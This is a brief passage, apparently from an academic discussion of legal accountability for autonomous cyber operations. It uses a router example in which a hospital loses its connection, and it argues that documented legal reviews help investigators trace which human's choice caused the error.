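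Jensen shows that many people have duties, but it may still be hard to find one who breached them. In the router example, an engineer sets λ, an analyst labels the hospital's link, a lawyer approves the expected use and a commander launches the system. Each may act reasonably on what the others provided, and the hospital may still lose its connection. A legal review that records who chose each limit, and on what evidence, can make the error easier to trace. Investigators could then check whether the analyst had an old map, the engineer set λ too low, or the commander sent the agent into a network that nobody had reviewed it for.
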